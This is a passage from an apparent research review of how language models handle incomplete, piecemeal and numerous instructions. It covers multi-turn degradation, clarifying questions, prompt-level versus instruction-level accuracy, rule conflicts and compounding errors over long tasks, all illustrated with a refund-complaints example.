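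With complete instructions, 76.5% of runs succeeded. When the constraints were missing, 77.5% of runs finished the task but none succeeded, because every finished run broke an unstated rule. When the goal was missing, only 13.8% finished. Users can usually see the failure when the goal is missing, but a missing constraint can lead to finished work that is unacceptable because it breaks a rule nobody mentioned. In the complaints task, for example, a model might find a missing price by opening a customer's payment records, which company rules forbid.

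The figure of zero reflects the design of the test, in which Huang and colleagues deliberately included tools that reached protected data or broke the rules. The result doesn't show how often ordinary work contains such traps, but it does show that current models' defaults give little protection against them. Success with complete prompts also didn't reliably predict success with incomplete ones. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with complete instructions and the two lowest average rates across the incomplete versions.

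### The cost of stating everything

Writing every requirement into the prompt prevents omissions, but models follow each instruction less reliably as the number grows. When Yang and colleagues stated requirements one at a time, models met them 98.7% of the time. With 19 in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. Some requirements conflicted, such as making a text easy to skim while obeying other rules about its format. For others, compliance fell sharply with no obvious conflict. GPT-4o, for instance, largely stopped using analogies and examples when that instruction was one of many.

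Yang and colleagues therefore tried stating only the requirements that a model would not meet by default. Each of the 20 requirements could be stated or left out. That gives 2^20 combinations, or just over a million, which is far too many to test. Their Bayesian optimiser tested only nine prompts, using the results so far to choose the next combination. They scored each prompt by the average rate at which its outputs met all the requirements, including those the prompt left out.

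They also adapted COPRO, an existing program that rewrites prompts, to use the same score. Both methods started from prompts that stated 19 requirements and wrote new prompts for Llama 3.3 70B. The switching method raised the average score by 3.8 points and shortened the prompts by 41–45%. The adapted COPRO raised the average score by 5.8 points, partly by grouping related requirements and ordering them more logically. Without the requirement-by-requirement score, COPRO and a prompt-improvement tool from OpenAI gave inconsistent results.

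The two methods raised the score from 83.5% to about 92% on product descriptions but added less than one point on travel advice. The score gives every requirement the same weight, so a missing visa reminder lowers it no more than a missing heading. A company could change the weights, but it would have to choose them itself.

More basically, the optimiser can only choose among requirements that someone has already listed, so it would not have found the rule about duplicates. Even after listing that rule, the company needs test batches that contain duplicates, or the optimiser may drop the rule because it never seems to matter. Leaving out a requirement that the model meets by default is also risky, since the default may change with the next update. Yang and colleagues recommend checking every known requirement after an update, including those the prompt doesn't state.

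### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Users often supply a missing requirement after seeing an answer that breaks it. The model then has the requirement in its context, but the result is often worse than if the first prompt had included it.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured the effect of supplying requirements late by cutting complete instructions into pieces they call shards. One example is a school maths problem that asks how long a boy named Jay will need to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the divided version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages give his speed, his target and the melting rate, with at most one piece per message.

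A second model, GPT-4o mini, played the user. It saw all the pieces, chose the one that best fitted the conversation so far and phrased it naturally. The model being tested could answer, ask a question or discuss the problem. The conversation ended when it gave a correct answer or when no pieces were left. Laban and colleagues note in the version published in 2026 that they counted the best answer in each conversation. This favoured models given the task in pieces, since a model that got everything at once had only one attempt.

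The drop could have come from the cutting and rewording, so the researchers also gave models all the pieces as a bulleted list in one message. They used two further conditions to test whether repetition helps. The table shows two models' average scores out of 100 on the four tasks with right or wrong answers (coding, database queries, tool calls and mathematics).

| Condition | How the model receives the requirements | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
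|---|---|---:|---:|
| Full | The original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concat | All the pieces as a list in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Sharded | At most one new piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Recap | As in Sharded, then all the pieces again in a final message | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Snowball | Each message repeats the earlier pieces and adds one | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The main experiment covered 15 models and six tasks, with more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Laban and colleagues summarise the result as a fall from about 90% to 65%. They also give an average loss of 39%, calculated from each model's proportional loss on each task. The drop varied by task, with GPT-4.1 falling from 96.6 to 72.6 on coding but from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. Models given the bulleted list kept 95.1% of their original performance on average, so rewording explains little of the drop.

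Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times under each condition to see whether models lost points because their best work got worse or because they did their best work less often. They call the 90th-percentile score aptitude and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles unreliability. When the instructions arrived in pieces, aptitude fell by about 15% and unreliability rose by 112%, leaving an average gap of about 50 points between a good run and a bad run of the same instruction.

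The models therefore still had most of the ability but didn't show it dependably. That is an elicitation gap, although the 90th percentile of ten runs is a generous standard that a model can meet with only one or two good results. Reducing randomness by setting the temperature to zero didn't close the gap. GPT-4o's unreliability was then 2.8 points when it got the full instruction and still about 30 when it got the instruction in pieces. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting an instruction into just two pieces made results much less reliable.

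### Early guesses that stay in the context

Laban and colleagues attribute much of the problem to models answering too soon. Suppose a user tells a model that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but doesn't yet mention melting. The model assumes that none melt and answers three hours. The user then adds that 2 melt every 15 minutes, which is 8 an hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. The model should restart the calculation, but its old answer is still in the context and can influence the new one.

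In the conversations, models often proposed full solutions early, filling in missing details with assumptions, and relied too much on those solutions later. Their answers grew longer as they patched earlier ones. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and neglected those in between. Long replies probably made things worse because they contained more assumptions, which the model could later mistake for the user's requirements. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others, and their replies were on average 33% longer.

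The same thing could happen with the refund report. Suppose a manager reads it and then tells the model to count duplicate complaints only once. The model subtracts $60 from the total but leaves "40 complaints" in the opening line and still lists the kettle twice in the table. It has in effect edited the old report, but the new rule required a recount.

Two further results support this explanation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did no worse at translating a document when each message added two sentences to it, presumably because new sentences don't make the earlier translation wrong. The recap condition, whose final message contains everything in the bulleted list, is more direct evidence. GPT-4o scored 76.6 with the recap and 90.9 with the list alone. The main difference was the earlier conversation, which seems to have kept lowering the score even after the model had every requirement.

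Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* by editing that history. They replayed finished conversations with the same user messages but replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and the model then wrote a new final answer. On tasks with right or wrong answers, this corrected 50.9% of the failures but turned 14.7% of the successes into failures. Because there were more successes than failures, the average score across all tasks rose by only 2.7 points.

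Earlier replies can do harm, but they can also contain useful work. Removing them raised tool-call scores by 22.3 points but lowered coding scores by 13.3, perhaps because a later program often builds on an earlier draft. Some of the conversations that succeeded after the removal might also have succeeded if the model had just answered again. To check this, the researchers reran 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, once with the earlier replies kept and once with them removed. Scores were 35.8 points higher with the replies removed, so chance alone doesn't explain the improvement for that model. About half the failed conversations still failed without the earlier replies, which suggests that early guesses are only part of the problem.

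In the same study, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 when instructions came in pieces instead of all at once, compared with 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. Laban's team has repeated its experiment with models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%. The largest improvement was in Python programming, where some models lost only 10–20%. The weakness is shrinking more slowly than many other limits measured in 2025.

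Training can also reduce the loss in performance that occurs when requirements arrive over several turns. *Found in Conversation* (2026) closed much of the gap in several models, including Llama 3.1 8B, by training them to behave in divided conversations as they already did when given everything at once. The training answers came from the models themselves, so the training had little chance to teach them how to solve the tasks. *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a model to keep a short running summary in place of the full conversation. The model was trained only on school maths problems cut into pieces, but it also improved on harder mathematics and on questions about long documents.

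### Whether models ask when they should

A model could avoid many wrong guesses by asking the user. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LHAW* by removing information from tasks that leading models could otherwise do, then letting each model question a simulated user who knew the missing details. In a set of 100 tasks involving outside software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every task at least once in three attempts when the instructions were complete. It solved 47% when information was missing, and 78% when information was missing but it could ask the user.

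Models differed widely in how often they asked questions. On the same tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of attempts and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Asking more is not always better, because each question interrupts someone and delays the work. A model judge found that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the attempts in which it asked any.

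In principle, a question is worth asking when the expected benefit of the answer exceeds the cost of the interruption. If the model has a 20% chance of guessing wrongly about the kettle and the mistake would cost $60, an answer is worth up to $12 of a manager's time. The prompt can also change how often a model asks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 attempts when Pu and colleagues told it the user was waiting to help, and 124 when they told it the user was very busy. It also recovered less of its lost performance when told the user was busy.

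How often a model asks for missing information depends heavily on the set-up, so no single figure describes it. On one set of simulated office tasks, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) used tasks from the same benchmark and found respective rates of 52%, 23% and 0%. It also found that the first question came late, on average 43% of the way through the work for GPT-5.2 and halfway for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By then, a model could have done much of the work on a wrong assumption. In ordinary conversation, models ask fairly often. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which gave models questions split into parts and a document search, 40.7% of replies asked for clarification and 44.2% attempted an answer.

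Some gaps are harder to deal with because they give a model no reason to ask. Huang and colleagues left their models' questions unanswered and estimated how much answers would have helped. For each run that contained a question, they substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. This raised success by 24.1 points when the goal was missing, but by only 3.2 when the constraints were missing. Success was zero without the constraints and about 76% with complete instructions, so the 3.2-point gain implies that the models asked questions in only about 4% of the runs with missing constraints.

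A model can finish a task without noticing that a prohibition was left out, but it can't easily continue if it doesn't know what to produce. In the complaints task, a letter with no price gives the model an obvious reason to ask a question, but it will treat the two letters about the kettle as one complaint only if it compares them. Vague wording can also hide missing details. Pu and colleagues found that a phrase such as "the file" often led models to make a confident wrong assumption, whereas removing the detail entirely sometimes made them notice that it was missing.

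### Starting again with one complete prompt

Late requirements may be only a nuisance if the user can gather them into one prompt and start a new conversation. Laban and colleagues recommend this, and their results with the bulleted list suggest that it recovers most of the loss. Once the first report reveals the problems with duplicates, dates and prices, the company can add three sentences to its original prompt and run it again. Weak evidence also suggests that a complete prompt can work better than waiting for the chatbot to ask questions. In a small comparison in *Less Back-and-Forth*, Ghosh (2026) found that prompts expanded with a checklist scored 7.50 out of 8, against 6.67 when the chatbot asked questions first and 5.67 for bare prompts. The comparison covered only four kinds of task and three chatbots, and the people who ran the chatbots also scored the answers.

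Restarting works only for requirements the user has already discovered. Unless someone checks the total, nobody learns about the kettle, and the new prompt has the same gap. A very long list of requirements also brings back the problem of following many instructions at once.

Sometimes a model can't start over because it has already paid refunds or written to customers. A new prompt then has to describe those actions so that the model doesn't pay anyone twice. Some information also doesn't exist at the start, such as a receipt that a customer sends three days later. In long tasks like these, requirements have to arrive in pieces, and the model has to revise its earlier decisions correctly.

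Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said, then taking the result to a new conversation. This saves effort, but the summary may include the model's own early assumptions as if they were the user's requirements, so the user should compare it with the original messages. Discarding all the earlier work can also be a mistake, as the spoiled successes in the replay experiment by Li and colleagues show. The company could paste the refund decisions that someone has checked into the new prompt as data and leave out the old report.

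## Following many instructions at once

Suppose the company puts all its missing requirements into one complete prompt. The model must then follow eight refund rules and twelve rules of form at once, which again causes the drop in compliance that Yang and colleagues measured. How much this matters depends on whether the company needs the model to obey most of the rules or all of them.

Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual instructions that a model follows. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of answers that follow every instruction. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, calculate both from one table, with a 1 for each instruction the model follows and a 0 for each one it breaks. Instruction-level accuracy is the average of all the entries. To get prompt-level accuracy, they multiply the entries for each answer, so a single 0 makes the product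 0, and then average the products.

If the model writes ten reports under the twelve rules of form and breaks one rule in each of four, it has followed 116 of 120 instructions, or 97%, but only six reports follow all twelve rules.

### From one rule to all of them

The arithmetic is the same as for repeated attempts. If a model follows each instruction with probability p, independently of the others, it follows all n with probability p^n. At p = 0.97, it follows all twelve rules of form with probability 0.69, so about three reports in ten break at least one. With 80 rules, the probability is about 0.09. For nine reports in ten to follow every rule, the company would need p to be about 0.991 with twelve rules and 0.9987 with 80.

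Real failures may cluster rather than occur independently. If a model breaks either all twelve rules or none in each report, 97% of its reports are perfect. If it never breaks two rules in the same report, the twelve failure rates of 3% add up to 36%, and only 64% are perfect. If failures are independent, 69% are perfect, which is near the bottom of that range.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured whether models tend to break certain rules together. Vasileva gave 15 models up to 12 rules per prompt, drawn from 36 kinds that a program could check. Across 601 pairs of rules, the average correlation between failures was only 0.067, on a scale where 0 means the failures are independent and 1 means they always coincide. The highest correlations, around 0.5, came from pairs that depend on the same feature of the answer. If one rule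 sets the number of sentences and another sets the first letter of each sentence, an answer with a sentence missing breaks both. In the refund report, a page limit and a word limit would probably fail together for the same reason.

The formula can also mislead when rules differ in difficulty, because it overestimates how often a model follows all of them. A model that always follows eleven rules and follows the twelfth 64% of the time averages 97%, but only 64% of its reports are perfect. Averaging over strong and weak models can make the estimate too low. With eight rules per prompt, Vasileva's 15 models followed 40.7% of the rules on average, so the formula gives a success rate of 0.407^8, or under 0.1%. The models actually followed all eight rules in 5.7% of answers, presumably because a few strong models did far better than the average. The company should therefore use rates for its own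 model and kind of prompt.

### How each rule suffers as the list grows

The probability of following each instruction usually falls as the number of instructions rises. To isolate this effect, Harada and colleagues took 216 writing tasks and added one to ten compatible rules to each, such as required keywords, length limits and bans on commas. They tested ten models and used programs to check whether the responses followed the rules.

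*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), which includes a long review of this literature, notes that GPT-4o followed a single rule 94% of the time but followed each of ten rules only 85% of the time. It followed all ten in 21% of answers (a model judge put the figure at 66%), close to the 20% expected if each rule is followed independently (0.85^10). At 94% per rule, the same calculation gives 54%. So roughly half the fall from 94% to 21% comes from needing to follow all ten rules in the same answer, and the rest comes from the model following each rule less often.

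When a prompt contains many rules, most of the failures may involve a single rule. In a second test, Harada and colleagues asked for short Python programs under up to six style rules. One rule limited lines to 79 characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it 97% of the time when it was the only rule, but 2% of the time when there were five others. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 99% to 20%. Their programs still worked about as often as before. Kutomanov points out that such data can't show how much of the drop comes from a limit of the model and how much from the rules making each other harder to follow. Either way, a company whose reports keep failing should count the failures for each rule before it shortens the whole list.

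*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested much longer lists with a benchmark called IFScale. Each of 20 models had to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words, taken from companies' annual filings. A program searched the report for the exact words. A model that returned only a list of words had to try again.

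The best model included 68% of 500 words. Accuracy declined in three ways:

- The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly perfect up to 150 words or more, then got worse quickly and varied more from run to run.
- GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost accuracy at a fairly steady rate.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout fell steeply after a small number of words and levelled off somewhere between 7% and 15%.

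As the lists of required words grew, models mostly left words out rather than altering them, as in writing "accountable" where the rule asked for "accountability". At 500 words, Llama 4 Scout omitted a word about 35 times as often as it altered one. Omissions are easy for a reader to miss because nothing on the page looks wrong. The reasoning models also took time to achieve their accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 12 seconds to write a report with 10 required words and more than seven minutes for one with 250.

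### Where the limit stands now

Those figures are for 2025 models, and newer ones do much better on the same test. In May 2026 Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems, ran IFScale again and published the results as *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. It first repeated the test on three of the original models and got curves similar to the original ones. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize built a list of 10,000.

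According to Arize, leading models start to lose track of instructions at close to 2,000, up from 200 to 300 a year earlier. The limit varies widely between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro began leaving out required words at about 750, while GPT-5.5 still included 99% of them at 5,000. Some models also failed in new ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output budget on reasoning and wrote little or no report, and GPT-5.5 occasionally stopped partway and wrote that the request was impractical.

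Two months later, Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, reported a far lower limit. Five models each wrote short essays with 10 to 160 rules to follow. Five rules were the same every time. They set a word-count range, the number of paragraphs, the first word and the closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The other rules required or banned particular words. The table shows the percentage of essays that broke no rules.

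| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

With 120 and 160 rules, no model wrote a single perfect essay.

Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. Arize reports instruction-level accuracy, while Eliav reports prompt-level accuracy. A model that follows each of 80 rules 95% of the time would almost never write an essay that follows all of them, because 0.95^80 is less than 2%. Similarly, GPT-5.5's 99% at 5,000 words means that a typical report is missing about 50 of them.

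The measures can't explain everything, though, since a model that includes all 500 words also has perfect prompt-level accuracy. The rules also differ. A keyword rule is satisfied as soon as the word appears anywhere, and a longer report leaves more room for the other keywords. Eliav's essays had to fit every required word within a set length range, and one banned word anywhere could make an essay fail. When Eliav scored only the five fixed rules, perfect results still disappeared by the time a prompt had 80 rules, which suggests that a few demanding rules caused many of the failures. Eliav also tested mostly smaller models and ran the two Qwen models without reasoning.

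Vasileva's experiment is the clearest research evidence on recent leading models, because it includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 did best, but once it was given seven rules, it followed all of them in fewer than half of its answers. It can therefore include thousands of given words and still fail with seven rules of other kinds. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three rules or fewer. Many of the rules are deliberately awkward, such as using no word twice or putting sentences in alphabetical order. As rules were added, accuracy on rules about structure, such as the number of sentences, fell about twice as fast, relative to its starting level, as accuracy on rules about particular words.

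Models follow ordinary instructions more reliably than precise rules of form. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on two sets of conversations. In one set, programs checked precise rules of form, such as putting a keyword at an exact position, and models followed 37.5% of them. In the other, model judges checked requirements such as keeping a persona or staying within a scope, and models followed 90.6%. Conversations in the second set had 6.8 requirements on average, and individual models met all of them in 53.0% to 76.5% of cases.

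In the first set, models followed a single rule in 33.4% of cases and all three rules, when given three, in 12.5%. They followed at most 40.1% of individual rules at any list length, so if following one rule didn't affect the chance of following another, they would follow all three no more than about 6% of the time. The mixture of strong and weak models could explain the higher observed rate. Task selection could too, because Xu and colleagues kept a combination of rules only if a strong model had satisfied all of them at least once in eight tries, which removes rules that work badly together.

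There is therefore no single number of instructions a model can follow. For the refund report, the kinds of rules matter more than having twenty of them. Models usually meet requirements like "start with the total" but often miss ones like "use exactly 300 words". None of these tests includes models from autumn 2026, so current limits may be higher.

Some of the measured failures come from the models' settings and are easy to reduce. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth to second in Vasileva's ranking when its output limit was raised from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, because it had been reaching the lower limit. Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B's score on Xu and colleagues' rules of form from 22.3% to 37.6%, though its responses grew from about 700 tokens to several thousand.

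Vasileva also tested three remedies, each on a few models. Asking for a plan before the answer made no consistent difference. Having the model check and revise its answer, or generating five answers and counting a success if any was perfect, usually raised the number of rules it could handle by one or two. The gain from five attempts was only about two-fifths of what it would have been if the attempts were independent, because a model that fails on a prompt tends to fail on it again.

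### Measuring load with rules that cannot interfere

The results are hard to compare partly because adding a rule usually changes the task as well as the length of the list. Twenty required words are harder to fit into a paragraph than ten, even for a person who remembers all of them. Kutomanov designed a test that avoids this problem.

The model receives a list of word replacements, such as "lake" to "stone", and a text made of random one-syllable nouns. It must copy the text, making every listed replacement and changing nothing else. Each replacement affects only its own word, and no replacement word appears in the original text, so following one rule never makes another harder. A program works out the correct answer in advance and compares the model's copy with it line by line, so that one skipped word doesn't make everything after it count as wrong. For each replacement, the program records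 whether it was right, its position in the text and its rule's position in the list.

Kutomanov fits a statistical model to these records and uses it to calculate what the paper calls instruction capacity, the largest number of rules a language model can be given while still getting a chosen share of replacements right. GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, had a capacity of about 37 or 38 rules at 95%, and about half that when every word in the text needed replacing. These numbers come from 2,958 prompts containing 642,430 replacements. At 95% accuracy per replacement, GPT-4o mini would apply 37 rules without a mistake only about 15% of the time if each rule came up once.

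A follow-up, *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026), revises the capacity estimates because the spread in difficulty between prompts changes with the load. It also distinguishes three kinds of error, which are losing the place in the text, failing to apply a rule, and changing words that should have stayed the same. A model processing the 40 complaints could make equivalent errors, and each would need a different fix. It could skip a complaint, fail to apply the 30-day limit to one that is too old, or refuse a valid claim under a rule that doesn't cover it.

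The method achieves this precision by using an unrealistic task. Replacing nouns in a meaningless text requires no judgement, so a capacity of 37 replacements is weak evidence of how many refund rules a model can apply. The method is mainly useful for comparing models, or versions of one model, on the same scale.

### Order, format and placement

People often put their most important rules first. Jaroslawicz and colleagues tested whether this helps by dividing the error rate in the last third of each list by the rate in the first third. With few instructions the ratio was close to 1, so position hardly mattered. It peaked at around 150 to 200 instructions, where models missed later instructions noticeably more often than earlier ones. Beyond 300 it fell to between 1.0 and 1.5 for most models, as they began to miss instructions throughout the list.

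Vasileva shuffled the order of up to 12 rules and found almost no link between a rule's position and whether the model followed it. Older experiments in Kutomanov's review found larger effects, but in different directions. With lists of up to 20 required words, GPT-4 was more likely to include the early ones and Llama 3 8B the late ones. Another study found that models did best when the hardest rules came first. For a list as short as the company's, reordering takes little effort but is unlikely to fix a failing report.

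Eliav varied the format and placement of the rules as well as their number. The rules appeared as plain text, continuous prose, a table or Markdown, a simple markup for headings and lists. They were in either the user's message or the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. No format was best for every model. Markdown made little difference to most of them, and Qwen 35B did better with plain text. Given 40 rules in prose, Gemini 3.5 Flash followed 18.1 percentage points fewer of them than in plain text, and some of its responses contained notes from checking the rules where the essay should have been.

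Placement mattered about as much, and the direction of its effect also differed between models. Moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku 4.5's instruction-level accuracy by 6.6 points and lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 8.7. It made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 5. A company that changes models should therefore test the placement of its rules again.

### Rules that compete with the task

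The rules about form might also make the model worse at deciding refunds or adding them up. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested for this by combining rules about form with school maths problems, factual questions and news articles to summarise. Programs checked the form and the answers of three models: o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B.

Adding a rule about form to a single maths problem lowered accuracy from 93.3% to 85.9% for o4-mini, from 87.8% to 84.4% for DeepSeek and from 94.4% to 83.3% for Llama. A company could notice losses of that size in its totals. The most striking drop, o4-mini's fall from 93% to 27%, is harder to interpret because it compares one problem without a rule to three problems with a rule. Mittal gives no score for three problems without a rule, so we can't tell how much of that drop the rule caused. The 27% also looks erratic, because o4-mini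 scored 54% on five problems with a rule.

Extra tasks also make models worse at following rules about form. Models followed such a rule in 86% to 89% of answers when they had no extra task, and in 67% to 72% when they also had to solve five maths problems. Compliance seemed to fall most for rules about the end of the answer. With one maths problem added, DeepSeek became 50 percentage points less likely to end with a required phrase, though Mittal tested only six prompts for each kind of rule. Compliance with bans on commas or particular words hardly fell. Mittal suggests that a ban is relevant to every token, while a closing phrase matters only after the model has written hundreds of tokens about something else. If the refund report must end with a standard legal sentence, it is worth checking separately that the sentence is there.

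Other experiments found less harm to the main task. In Harada and colleagues' test, the Python programs kept working as style rules accumulated. In IFScale, most models wrote coherent reports even when they had to include 500 words from a list. The exceptions were o3 and o4-mini, which kept their reports short. With 500 words to include, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list.

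The company can measure interference on its own task by running the same batches of complaints with and without the twelve rules of form. If the totals are right more often without them, the rules are reducing accuracy.

### Rules that contradict each other

Long lists are also more likely to contain conflicting rules. Twelve rules form 66 pairs and twenty form 190, so the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the list. When Vasileva's program combined rules at random, it rejected about 32% of sets of four and 98% of sets of twelve because no answer could satisfy them. The rules in that experiment were unusually strict, so an ordinary list should contain far fewer conflicts.

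Vasileva also gave models 444 deliberately impossible prompts, such as one to avoid the letter "e" and include the word "telephone". Across all 15 models, there was a pattern in which rule they broke. When a required word conflicted with a banned letter, models included the word 73% of the time and never avoided the letter. When a ban on digits conflicted with a rule that needed numbers, they followed the ban 91% of the time and never met the other rule. If a user doesn't notice a conflict, the model will therefore tend to follow its usual pattern, which may not match what the user cares about.

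Some models refuse when rules seem too hard, but a refusal doesn't reliably show that the rules contradict each other. Refusals made up about half of the failures of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, even though a correct answer existed. The share was 17% for GPT-5.5 and below 1% for Llama models and Grok 4.1.

Other rules make each other harder to follow without being strictly incompatible. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines one rule as interfering with another if answers that follow the first score below average on the second, and as enhancing it if they score above average. "Give a reason for every rejected claim" probably interferes with "keep the report to one page". Following both is possible in a month with five rejections but may not be possible in a month with thirty, so a prompt that passed every test can start to fail when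 the complaints change. The company could prevent this by stating which rule takes priority, for instance by allowing a second page when there are more than ten rejections.

### Rules that fade over a conversation

A model may follow a rule at first and later stop while the rule still applies. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. It used rules about style, format and length from real chats, leaving out those that models follow without being told. A model judge then checked every reply from ten open-weight models and one small commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

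With one rule given at the start, accuracy fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% with three rules given at the start, and by 63% with three rules introduced one at a time. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did best, but its accuracy still fell by up to 12% with one rule, 25% with three rules from the start and 40% with three introduced one at a time.

The 63% figure overstates the fading, because those conversations had one rule in the first turn and three in the last. Even so, once both groups had three rules, models did worse if they had received the rules separately. Replacing an old rule with a new one brought accuracy back to its starting level, so the models could still follow a new instruction late in a conversation. But after each replacement, accuracy fell faster than it had the first time.

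Some models may no longer have had the rule in their context, because the software dropped the earliest turns when a conversation became too long. But in one version of the test, the user had stated every active rule within the previous 15 turns, and average accuracy still fell by 27%.

Xu and colleagues found that, in conversations of four to ten turns, models followed rules from the opening message as often as rules from the last one. The obvious explanation for the difference from SEQUOR is that these conversations were shorter. Another is that Xu and colleagues gave the models earlier replies that a strong model had written in advance. In SEQUOR, each model continued from its own replies, so any lapse stayed in the context and may have encouraged the next one.

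### Repeating the rules near the end

A common remedy is to repeat the instructions just before the model answers. In MMMT-IF, a 2024 experiment that Kutomanov describes, models answered questions about images over as many as 20 turns while the user kept adding rules, up to six at a time. The share of rules they followed fell from 81% in the first turn to 64% in the twentieth. Repeating all the current rules at the end of the input raised the share by 22.3 percentage points on average. This suggests that finding rules scattered through the conversation was harder for the models than following them.

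Mittal reports even better results with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions, but the reminder may not be the only cause. Models followed a single rule in 90–100% of answers with the reminder and roughly 66–88% without it. The prompts with the reminder also put the rule under a prominent heading and left out a writing task that the other prompts included, so the model had less to do. When the prompt included one maths problem, responses averaged 317 tokens with the reminder and 624 without it. The missing task may also explain why models given the reminder often did better than models given no maths problem at all.

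A second experiment, with up to five rules per prompt, compared the same prompts with and without the reminder. The reminder improved results by an average of 5.8 points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama and 1.7 for DeepSeek. Its effect on individual combinations ranged from a 25-point gain to a 20-point loss, but each combination was tested on only ten prompts.

MMMT-IF repeated the rules themselves, while Mittal's reminder only told the model to follow the instructions above. Repeating the rules has better evidence behind it, at least when they are far from the end of the input. In the company's prompt, 40 complaints may separate the rules of form from the point where the model starts writing. Copying the twelve rules below the last complaint would add perhaps 200 tokens, and the company could test the change on old batches before relying on it.

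## Errors that build up over many steps

To process 40 complaints correctly, a model has to follow every rule for each one. One wrong refund makes the total wrong, so a long task can fail even when every step is easy.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates two abilities that long tasks require. Planning is deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution is carrying them out. For the complaints, a reasonable plan is to take each letter in turn, sort it, decide the refund and add it to a running total. A model can write this plan or receive it in the prompt and still add one refund twice at letter 23. Describing the plan more clearly would do little to prevent that mistake, so it helps to know which ability failed.

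### A simple model of long tasks

If a model gets each step right with the same probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake, it gets all t steps right with probability p^t. The same formula applies to following many rules in one answer.

Forty complaints with three steps each make 120 steps. If the model gets each step right 99.5% of the time, it finishes all 120 without a mistake 55% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 89%. Someone who checked only a handful of steps would probably see no difference between the two.

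The formula also gives the horizon length, H, which is the number of steps a model completes without error at a chosen success rate, s. Setting p^H equal to s and taking natural logarithms gives H = ln(s)/ln(p). The table lists H, rounded to the nearest step, for several values of p.

| Step accuracy | Chance of completing 120 steps | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 90% success |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
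| 90% | under 0.001% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 30% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.5% | 55% | 138 | 21 |
| 99.9% | 89% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

When p is close to 1, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task a model can complete. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% looks small on a test of single steps, but it lengthens the horizon from 69 steps to 138. At low accuracy, a much larger improvement, from 50% to 60% per step, lengthens the horizon only from 1 step to about 1.4. Sinha and colleagues argue that tests of short tasks can therefore make progress seem to slow while models are becoming able to do much longer work.

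A figure for step accuracy means little without a definition of a step. Deciding one refund takes eight policy checks. If the model gets each check right 99.9% of the time, it gets the whole decision right only 99.2% of the time. If every check counts as a step, the batch has 400 steps instead of 120, and 99.9% accuracy per step gives a 67% chance of getting the whole batch right instead of 89%.

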